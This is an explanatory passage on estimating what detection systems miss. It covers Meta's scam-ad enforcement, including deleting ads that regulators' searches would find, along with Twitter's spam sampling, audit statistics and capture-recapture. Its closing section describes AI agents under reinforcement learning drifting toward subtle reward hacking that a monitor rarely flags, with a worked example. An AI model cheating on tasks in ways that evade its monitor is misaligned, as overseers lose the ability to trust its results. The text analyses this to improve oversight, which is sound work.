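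The true recall could be lower than these figures, because coded expressions that both annotators failed to recognise, most likely the best-hidden ones, would count as ordinary language. The test also left out images and sound, which carry much of the meaning in the videos that Shaveet and colleagues describe. The researchers deliberately included many posts with suspected coded terms, so the share of posts that contained code, about 45 per cent, isn't an estimate of how common coded language is.

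People also use coded language to talk about their own illness or abuse without a filter removing the post, so a platform could not simply delete everything a model flagged. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend detecting coded language only as an early screening step, with a separate judgement about whether the message is harmful.

Better detection could push committed groups towards more obscure codes. However, the more heavily people disguise a message, the harder it is for readers to understand as well as for classifiers to catch, according to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026), which used language models in place of human readers. A close community can teach its members a difficult code, but a newcomer would be less likely to understand it or to find the posts by accident.

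## Scam advertisements at Meta: removing what regulators could find

Scammers pay Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for the scam advertisements it leaves up, whereas an email provider earns nothing from the spam its filter misses. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that describe how the company weighed this income against enforcement. The reports appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

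One document projected that about 10 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give an updated figure. Another document estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year. Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that Meta fights scams aggressively because neither users nor honest advertisers want them. Reuters chose what to quote, so the documents are better evidence of what some staff measured and proposed than of everything Meta did.

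### Banning only at 95 per cent certainty

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95 per cent. It let likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising but charged them more.

The following made-up scores show the effect of such a high threshold. They cover 1,000 suspicious advertisers, half of them fraudsters. In this example the scores are accurate, meaning that 80 per cent of the advertisers with a score of 80 per cent are fraudsters.

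| Score | Fraudsters with this score | Honest advertisers with this score | Fraudsters missed if Meta bans from this score up | Honest advertisers banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 2 | 402 | 2 |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 242 | 42 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 92 | 192 |
| 23% | 92 | 308 | 0 | 500 |

With a threshold of 95 per cent, Meta would ban only the top group. Precision would be 98 per cent and recall about 20 per cent. If Meta also banned the next group, it would stop another 160 fraudsters but remove another 40 honest businesses.

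Among advertisers who score exactly 95 per cent, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business. Setting the threshold for a ban there makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business does as much damage as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Spam filters also use high thresholds, but the recipient of an email suffers from both kinds of mistake. Meta loses revenue when it bans anybody, honest or not, while the victims bear most of the losses from a missed scam. A document from November 2024 stated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

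Meta sells advertising space by auction. It charged suspected scammers higher prices, called "penalty bids" in the documents, which made it harder for them to win. Meta therefore sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Higher prices probably drive out the least profitable scams first, so the scams that take the most money from each victim may be the most likely to survive.

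Enforcement also depended on how much an advertiser spent. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. If 10 per cent of revenue did come from prohibited ads, the team could have removed only about 1.5 per cent of that income, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser. Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

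A lower threshold would still have allowed many scams, because Meta's rules didn't cover them. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams in 2024, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke the letter of its policies. A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have passed about 112 of the examples, including offers of fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies.

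Meta did enforce more strictly against Chinese advertisers for a time. China bans Facebook and Instagram, but its companies can advertise on them to people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new Chinese agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

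The crackdown probably had an effect, since the figures fell and then rebounded. The size of that effect is harder to judge because the figures come from Meta's own assessment of which ads broke its rules. The same pattern would have appeared if advertisers had disguised banned ads during the crackdown and stopped afterwards.

### Deleting what the searches returned

Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of ads, searchable by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators, upset by investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements, were using it as a simple test of Meta's enforcement. Meta feared that Japan would soon require it to verify every advertiser's identity.

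According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta responded by identifying the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. Staff ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the ad library and from Meta's platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. The documents describe this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and say the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

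Suppose Meta is running 100,000 ads in a country, 2,000 of them scams. The regulators' usual searches return 1,000 ads, including 300 of the scams. Meta's staff run those searches before the regulators do and delete all 300.

| | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams among the ads regulators find | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Scams among all ads | 2% | 1.7% | 15% |

To the regulators, the problem seems to disappear. If users are equally likely to see any ad, the proportion of scams among the ads they see falls by about 15 per cent, because the regulators' searches covered 15 per cent of the scams. It falls by less if scammers replace the deleted ads with new ones that avoid the search keywords.

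Stone told Reuters that the practice was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". The deletions were real, and Meta was also running a wider campaign against scam ads in Japan at the time. If the regulators' keywords had covered nearly all the scams, users would have benefited almost as much as the search results suggested. But regulators can't infer that benefit from a search that finds few scams once staff have used the same search to decide what to delete.

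A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared. The cleaner searches may have contributed to that decision, but the ministry responsible declined to comment.

Meta added the method to what the documents call its "general global playbook", for use in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to mimic what regulators might search for. Meta also changed the library so that any new search made its systems check the resulting ads again. Regulators therefore couldn't fully avoid the problem by choosing unpredictable keywords. If they repeated a search a week later, they might find fewer scams because their first search had led Meta to remove some.

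The same thing can happen in any audit if the company knows which cases the auditor will check. The easiest way for the company to improve its result is to enforce the rules on those cases, much as drivers in Britain had most reason to slow down within range of a speed camera. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team whose job is to reduce the number of scam ads that regulators see will naturally search where regulators search. Auditors can avoid this by randomly sampling the ads that users saw, as long as the company can't predict which ads they will pick.

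### Verification in Taiwan and scams in other countries

Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, first those selling financial products and later all of them. Meta staff wrote that the company would be liable for $180,000 per unverified scam ad, and calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan. Meta complied before the deadline.

According to Reuters, about 18 per cent of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, had broken at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products before the change. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29 per cent in Taiwan and Singapore, which had also made it compulsory. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scams fell by 96 per cent over a year and impersonation scams by 94 per cent. These figures cover only two types of scam, so they would miss scammers who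 switched to selling fake health products. During that year, the ministry had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a portal where citizens could report them.

Part of the decline came from scam ads moving to other countries. Many scammers had chosen several countries for the same ad, so when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its delivery system showed the ad more often in the remaining countries. According to a document from March 2025, this moved the revenue to those countries and would move the harm there too. The scammers didn't have to do anything to switch, so the switching cost $k$ in the earlier model was zero.

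This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because Meta could track the same ads from one country to another. Reuters reports that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue but does not give the amount. For example, if 70 per cent of the blocked scam views reappeared elsewhere, a 29 per cent fall in Taiwan would reduce scam views worldwide by only about 9 per cent of Taiwan's original number.

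Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, found the same difference between countries in November 2025, when he bought test ads that asked people if they wanted a return of 10 per cent a week. Meta's system blocked the ads in Taiwan and Singapore but showed them to more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He had bought them through agencies whose accounts had extra protection against automatic removal, so an ordinary advertiser might have had less success.

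Staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless Meta enforced it globally. They estimated that global enforcement would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking advertisers. The documents describe Meta's position as "reactive only", meaning it would accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced or tries to weaken regulation. He said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools.

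The documents offer some support for that. One analysis found that verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones, and part of the difference may be that some verified advertisers were more honest to begin with. In late 2024, half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese agencies broke Meta's rules. These agencies placed ads for other businesses, so Meta knew who the agency was but not who was behind the ad.

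Meta has since expanded verification. It planned to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent in March, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses (Meta, 2026).

### What Meta's own figures measure

According to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), user reports of scam ads fell by more than 50 per cent in 15 months. Stone told Reuters they fell by 58 per cent over 18 months. Meta also says that in 2025 it removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, and took down 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres.

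User reports are the most informative of these measures because they don't depend on Meta's classifiers. They would fall if there were fewer scam ads, but also if the ads were better disguised or users had stopped reporting them. Users had some reason to stop, since staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages, though this estimate did not cover ads.

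The 92 per cent figure counts only ads that Meta removed, so it does not measure recall, the share of all scam ads that Meta removes. Suppose Meta removes 92 ads on its own and another 8 after users report them. If it ignored the reports, those 8 would stay up and the figure would rise to 100 per cent.

The number of removals is also hard to interpret. Although it is much smaller than an internal estimate that Meta showed users 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day, the two figures probably aren't comparable, because the estimate appears to count views and one ad can have millions of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.15 to 0.16 per cent, but for scam ads it gives only the number removed and the share removed before anyone reported them. Meta says future reports will contain more data on scams.

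Outsiders still find scams that Meta has missed. Reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre, led Meta to take down 26,255 pages in 2025, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Debunk.org estimated that these pages were associated with 5.9 million ads.

### Courts and regulators by December 2026

The most serious threat to Meta so far comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses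 that rely on its services (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. The internal estimate of the first-year cost of universal verification is slightly lower, at about $11.6 billion when scaled to the same revenue. But the Commission may well impose a much smaller fine, and Meta would lose the revenue from blocked advertisers every year, so the fine alone may not make verification the cheaper choice.

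Courts have mostly sided with Meta. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a judge relied on it to dismiss the original complaint of two financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated. The same judge refused Meta this protection in a related case because Meta's own AI tools had generated the images and text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). That case later failed on other grounds.

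A court in Yokohama, Japan, dismissed a claim by fraud victims in October 2026. It found that Meta could not easily have recognised the ads as fraudulent when it published them, and had no general duty to verify them, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026). The plaintiffs plan to appeal, and similar cases are before five other Japanese courts. If liability depends on what a platform could easily have recognised, platforms have less reason to get better at recognising scams.

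The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue it over scams. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the state's examples is an ad for a supposed way to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days. The Ad Library held over 2,000 versions of it. A search that finds scams is good evidence even if Meta has removed scam ads from the results, because removing them can only make the problem look smaller. Rhode Island has asked the court to appoint a monitor. A monitor with access to Meta's records of what it showed users could check ads that no keyword search would have returned.

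## Estimating what detection misses: Twitter's 5 per cent and four methods

When Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, the company had been checking random samples of its accounts for many years. It told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day and can be shown advertisements. Musk thought the share was much higher. On 16 May Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, explained in 13 tweets how the company dealt with spam, and Musk replied with a poop emoji (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk just responded to the Twitter CEO with a poop emoji*, 2022).

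### What the 5 per cent measured

In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, Twitter (2022) described its method. Every quarter, staff drew thousands of accounts at random from those Twitter counted as daily users. Several trained reviewers separately checked each account against the rules on spam and manipulation. They could see the account's posts as well as private data, such as how the owner had registered.

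Once Twitter recognised an account as spam, it stopped counting it as a daily user, so the sample contained only accounts that Twitter had not yet caught. The 5 per cent was therefore an upper limit on the residual, as a share of active accounts. The Information put the number of daily users at 229 million, which would allow for up to about 11 million undetected spam accounts. (Agrawal also mentioned that Twitter locked millions of accounts a week for failing a CAPTCHA or similar check, but that is only a count of catches.)

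Outsiders had long given higher figures. In written questions that Twitter (2018) answered for the US Senate, Senator Mark Warner cited researchers who thought that as many as 15 per cent of accounts, or 48 million, were automated. That percentage is based on about 320 million accounts, a larger group than the daily users, and an automated account isn't necessarily spam.

Both figures could be right. Suppose that 25 million of the 48 million automated accounts are inactive on a typical day, 10 million are harmless bots that the rules allow, such as weather alerts, and Twitter has already recognised 4 million as spam and excluded them. That leaves 9 million undetected spam accounts, which would be 4.5 per cent of 200 million daily users.

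Outsiders also had to work from public data, often with classifiers that missed many bots and flagged many people as bots. According to Dang and Paul (2022), Twitter said outsiders could not calculate the share because it depended on private information. This may well have been true, but it also meant that they could not check Twitter's answer. Musk's lawyers later argued that Twitter was greatly understating the share, though they called their own analysis partial and preliminary. Musk completed the purchase in October, before any court had ruled on this.

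Sampling error was probably minor. If reviewers found 200 spam accounts among 5,000, the estimate would be 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 3.5 to 4.6. The reviewers' mistakes matter much more. If they recognised only half of the spam accounts in the sample, the true share would be about 8 per cent. In the 2017 spambot study, human judges recognised only 24 per cent of the newer bots. Twitter's reviewers had more information and presumably did better, but the letter gives no error rate for them.

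The published figure was also too coarse to show a trend. Twitter had reported "fewer than 5 per cent" since 2013, and that statement would have stayed true even if the share had risen from 1 to 4 per cent.

### Meta's prevalence and proactive rate

Meta samples views of content rather than accounts. According to its methods page, *Prevalence*, reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram, and the company divides the estimated number of views of violating content by the estimated number of all views. A post seen by a thousand people therefore counts a thousand times as much as one seen by a single person. Facebook (2019) compared the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

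Meta's *proactive rate*, of which the 92 per cent figure for scam ads was an example, is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. These are some of the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and, for child exploitation, The Pioneer's *Meta deploys AI tools to curb child abuse ads* (2026):

| Measure | Share of what? | Latest figure |
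|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | All views | 0.07–0.08%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | All views | 0.20–0.21%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Precision of enforcement, Facebook | All removals | About 91%, mid-2026 |
| Proactive rate for child sexual exploitation, Facebook and Instagram | All content acted on | Over 97%, first half of 2026 |

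Of these measures, only prevalence includes violations that Meta missed. The proactive rate can also change because of outside events. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Suppose Meta normally acts on 10 million posts in a quarter and finds 8 million of them before anyone reports them, a rate of 80 per cent. If it also catches all 10 million spam posts automatically, the rate rises to 90 per cent, even though its detectors have not improved.

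Rosen (2021), then the Meta executive in charge of work on hate speech, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 to over 97 per cent but "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Rosen preferred prevalence, which was about 5 views of hate speech in every 10,000.

Meta's proactive rate for child exploitation content would reveal little about adaptation. Meta says offenders have moved to advertisements that look harmless but lead to illegal material on other sites. In the first half of 2026 it acted on 33.2 million items of child exploitation content. Even if it had missed all the disguised advertisements, its proactive rate would still have been over 97 per cent.

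Catch counts can also mislead when they rise. Meta (2026) reported that it acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. By its estimate, fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of daily users in the third quarter and 5 per cent in the fourth. Meta caught 59 per cent more fakes and the share that remained seems to have grown anyway. (Both percentages are rounded, so the real increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points.)

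Prevalence leaves out private conversations, so it misses offenders who move from public posts to direct messages. It also depends on how reviewers label the sample. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent of views in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook.

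Language models may now affect both enforcement and measurement. Meta credits them with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views at the end of 2025 to the figure in the table. In March 2026 it said that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If similar models detect violations and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same posts both times, and prevalence would seem to fall further than it had. Meta hasn't published enough about these tools to tell whether this happened.

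### Auditing what the detector did not flag

Twitter and Meta both use versions of the simplest method, which is to check a random sample of what is left. Suppose a company runs a detector on 1,000,000 user sessions and flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers find that 60 per cent of the flags are correct, so the company has caught 6,000 violations. They then read 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find three more. The estimated number of missed violations is

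$$\frac{3}{1{,}000} \times 990{,}000 = 2{,}970$$

This makes 8,970 violations in all, and the detector's recall is about 67 per cent.

An estimate based on three cases is very imprecise. The 95 per cent range runs from roughly 600 to 8,700 missed violations, so recall could be anywhere from 41 to 91 per cent. The ends of the range correspond to true rates of 0.06 and 0.87 per cent among unflagged sessions. At the lower rate, an audit of this size would find three or more violations only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the higher rate it would find three or fewer equally rarely. If reviewers read ten times as many sessions and found 30 violations, the estimate would be the same but the range would narrow to about 2,000 to 4,200.

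An audit that finds no violations only puts an upper limit on how many were missed. If a share $p$ of unflagged sessions are violations, the chance that $n$ random sessions are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5 per cent when $p$ is more than about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean sessions the limit is 0.3 per cent, or up to 2,970 missed violations. To be reasonably sure that it had missed fewer than 100, the company would need to read about 29,700 sessions without finding a violation.

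Meta has this problem with rare violations, so it publishes only an upper limit for them. To support a limit of 0.04 per cent, its example figure for terrorist propaganda, it would need to sample about 7,500 views and find no violations.

Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily where they expect to find violations, as Meta does for some types of content, and then weighting the results. The obvious guide is the detector's own scores, but these can mislead because offenders who learn to look innocent to the detector will score low. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and 950,000 scored low, and reviewers read 500 from each group. They find 20 violations among the near misses, which implies 1,600 in that group, and none among the low scorers. The upper limit on the violation rate among the low scorers is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, so that group could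 still contain up to 5,700 violations.

Random audits also assume that auditors recognise violations when they see them. When offenders improve their disguises, auditors may start to miss violations at the same time as the detector does. Suppose the number of missed violations grows from 2,970 to 5,000, and auditors who used to recognise all of them now recognise 40 per cent. An audit of 1,000 sessions would then find about two violations instead of three. The company would estimate that it had missed 1,980 violations and report that the number had fallen by a third, when it had risen by two thirds. The sample also has to be unpredictable, and the Japanese regulators' searches in Meta's Ad Library were predictable.

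### Correcting for the detector's errors

An auditor who flags one innocent session in a thousand as a violation would add about 990 violations to the estimate above, a third of the total. False positives are a problem whenever violations are rare. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and gave a correction.

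Their correction needs the detector's recall, $r$, and its *specificity*, $s$, the share of innocent items that it correctly leaves alone. If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the share of all items that the detector flags is

$$a = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$$

The first part is the violations it catches and the second is the innocent items it flags by mistake. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

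Suppose a detector with a recall of 80 per cent flags 2 per cent of items. The estimate then depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97.5% | Below zero |

At a specificity of 98 per cent, a detector would flag 2 per cent of items if all of them were innocent, so the flags are no evidence of any violations. The formula can also give a negative estimate, which is impossible as a true rate. Ausvet, an epidemiology company whose online calculator applies the correction, treats such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Recall matters less in this example. With specificity at 99 per cent, raising recall from 60 to 90 per cent only lowers the estimate from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent. The formula gives no estimate if a detector is as likely to flag an innocent item as a guilty one, because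 the denominator is then zero.

Researchers at Bristol Vaccine Centre, who publish software for this correction, warn that exact values for recall and specificity are very hard to obtain. A medical laboratory can measure recall by testing blood from patients known to have the disease, but an enforcer usually measures it on violations it has already caught, which tend to be easier to detect.

When adversaries adapt, old measurements of recall become wrong. In the opening spam example, the filter's recall fell from 74 to 21 per cent when many spammers switched to the better-disguised type. A mail service that still used 74 per cent in the formula would estimate that it had received about 200 spam messages instead of the actual 700.

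Innocent behaviour can change too. If honest people start using language models to write their posts, a detector that looks for machine-written text will flag more innocent posts. Suppose that, in the example with a flag rate of 2 per cent, specificity drops from 99 to 98 per cent while true prevalence stays at 1.3 per cent. The detector now flags about 3 per cent of items, and anyone who still assumes a specificity of 99 per cent will conclude that prevalence has doubled to 2.5 per cent.

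### Comparing what two detectors catch

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two detectors and doesn't require knowing either detector's recall in advance.

Suppose one detector catches 60 violations and another catches 50, with 30 in common. (Reviewers have confirmed them all, so there are no false positives.) The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60 violations, which suggests that it finds about half of all violations. Since it found 50, there should be about 100:

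$$\hat{N} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the detectors found 80 different violations, so about 20 escaped both. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If both detectors had happened to catch 24 of the same violations instead of 30, the estimated total would be 125 instead of 100.

The calculation assumes that being caught by one detector doesn't make a violation any more likely to be caught by the other. This is rarely true, because some violations are harder for every detector. Suppose the 100 violations above are the easy ones and there are another 100 that each detector finds only 5 per cent of the time. Each detector then catches five more, but they will hardly ever catch the same ones. The next table gives the average results for this mix, and for a case in which 90 offenders have switched from easy violations to hard ones:

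| Easy | Hard | First detector | Second detector | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 65 | 55 | 30.25 | 118 | 200 |
| 10 | 190 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 65 | 200 |

Adding 100 hard violations raises the estimate by only 18. When offenders then switch, the estimate falls from 118 to 65, although the number of violations stays the same and the number that escape both detectors rises from about 110 to 173. Two detectors that offenders can fool with the same disguise therefore give false reassurance. Detectors that use unrelated evidence, such as the text of a message and complaints from its recipients, make a better pair.

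However, pairing them can cause the opposite error. If one detector specialises in violations that the other cannot see, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The same happens if a platform deletes whatever its classifier catches before users can report it, because almost nothing will then appear on both lists, however good the classifier and the users are. The two detectors therefore need to examine the same items before anyone acts on them.

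### Planting known violations

An enforcer can also create violations, mix them with ordinary activity and count how many the detector flags. The Telegram study did this with campaigns written by a language model, and the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz did it on a very small scale with test advertisements on Facebook. According to The Pioneer, Meta now uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its defences against child exploitation.

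If a company plants 200 violations and its detector catches 160, recall for violations of that kind is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 74 to 85. Because the company planted the violations itself, it knows the right answer for each one, which it can't know for certain in an audit or a comparison of detectors.

But the result applies only to the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant. If the detector that caught 6,000 real violations has a recall of 80 per cent, there were 7,500 violations and it missed 1,500. Now suppose that the planted cases resemble 7,000 of the real violations, and that another 4,000 use a newer method that the detector catches only 10 per cent of the time. It would still catch 6,000, made up of 5,600 of the familiar kind and 400 of the new kind, but it would have missed 5,000 out of 11,000.

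A fixed set of planted cases becomes less representative each time offenders change their methods. The detector can still appear to improve when tested on that set, because developers who know which cases it missed will improve it on those. Paying skilled people to invent new ways past the detector helps keep the set up to date. Each success proves that an evasion is possible but doesn't show how many real offenders use it.

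Planted cases are perhaps most useful for checking the reviewers. Suppose a company mixes 40 of them into the 1,000 unflagged sessions it sends for review, and the reviewers recognise 30. If the reviewers are equally good at recognising real violations, the three they found in the earlier audit imply that the sample contained about four, and the estimate rises from 2,970 to 3,960. If real violations are better disguised than the planted ones, the new estimate is still too low.

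### Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an accident lets researchers see what ordinary detection missed. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest American audit firms, audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and investors were looking for another Enron.

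Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If both groups had been equally dishonest, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything at Andersen's former clients, then

$$\text{share normally detected} = \frac{\text{rate of exposure at other companies}}{\text{rate of exposure at former Andersen clients}}$$

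Dyck and colleagues' totals imply serious accounting corrections at about 51 of the 353 former clients (14.4 per cent) and about 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.34, so normal scrutiny seems to expose only about a third of such cases. The ratio was 0.29 for fraud exposed by auditors, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. Their best estimate, which combines accounting corrections with fraud exposed by auditors, is 0.33, with a 95 per cent range of 0.24 to 0.45.

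Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing it in a typical year. (This is alleged fraud, because the companies settled and no court established intent.)

Two checks mostly support the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, they did not look significantly worse on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. For accounting corrections and SEC actions, the ratio was close to one, as it should be if the assumption holds. For securities lawsuits it was 0.63, which could be chance but is less reassuring.

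The scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds, which makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low. If it exposed 80 per cent of frauds, normal detection would find about 27 per cent of them rather than 33. Companies that Andersen hadn't audited probably also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which lowers the estimate further.

The 10 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that much fraud goes undetected. It applies a detection rate based on accounting misconduct to all securities fraud, including cases such as undisclosed price-fixing. Using the rate of 0.47 from securities lawsuits themselves would give about 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues argue that 0.47 is too high because new auditors would not have uncovered most of the fraud unrelated to accounting. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows how much too high it is. An earlier draft of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales,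 2014) put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

A strength of this experiment is that nobody expected it. The frauds had already begun when the scrutiny did, so companies could not have avoided committing them or hidden them better in advance. A platform could similarly choose accounts at random and investigate their past activity far more thoroughly than usual. If it announced the investigation beforehand, or ran one every January, offenders could clean up their accounts or hide their activity better in time. Investigators would then find little more in the chosen accounts than in the others, and the platform would wrongly conclude that its ordinary detection caught nearly everything.

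## AI agents: how detection feeds back into behaviour

The dishonest managers in the Andersen study, like spammers and ad fraudsters, knew that somebody might catch them and had good reason to avoid it. An AI agent may know nothing about its monitor and gain nothing by getting past it. Its behaviour can still come to depend on what the monitor catches, because developers use the results of detection when they build and run agents. This can happen in four ways:

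- A monitor's verdict counts towards the reward in training, so flagged behaviour becomes rarer.
- Developers compare several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags.
- An agent sees, while it is working, that a check has rejected its work or a teammate's.
- Text about monitors and what they catch ends up in the training data of later models.

Training and release decisions can favour behaviour that monitors miss, even if no model tries to evade them. Similarly, farmers who weeded by hand unintentionally bred barnyard grass that looks like rice, because they left the plants they mistook for rice.

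### Training on a monitor's verdicts

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If the grader has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them to get a good score, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent might write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. One remedy is to add a monitor that takes away the points for any hack it flags.

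Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its attempts. In 8 per cent it cheats in an obvious form that the monitor flags 90 per cent of the time, and in 2 per cent it cheats in a subtler form that the monitor flags 10 per cent of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average, because the tasks are hard. A cheat earns 1 point if the monitor misses it and nothing otherwise. If each round of training changes the frequency of each behaviour in proportion to its average score, this happens:

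| | Obvious cheating | Subtle cheating | All cheating | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| After one round | 1.7% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| After two rounds | 0.3% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| After three rounds | 0.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 1.2% |

After one round, cheating has almost halved and the monitor appears successful. After three rounds, the model cheats more than it did at the start, while the monitor flags about a sixth as many attempts. The outcome depends on the reward for honest attempts. If they earned 0.95 points, both kinds of cheating would decline.

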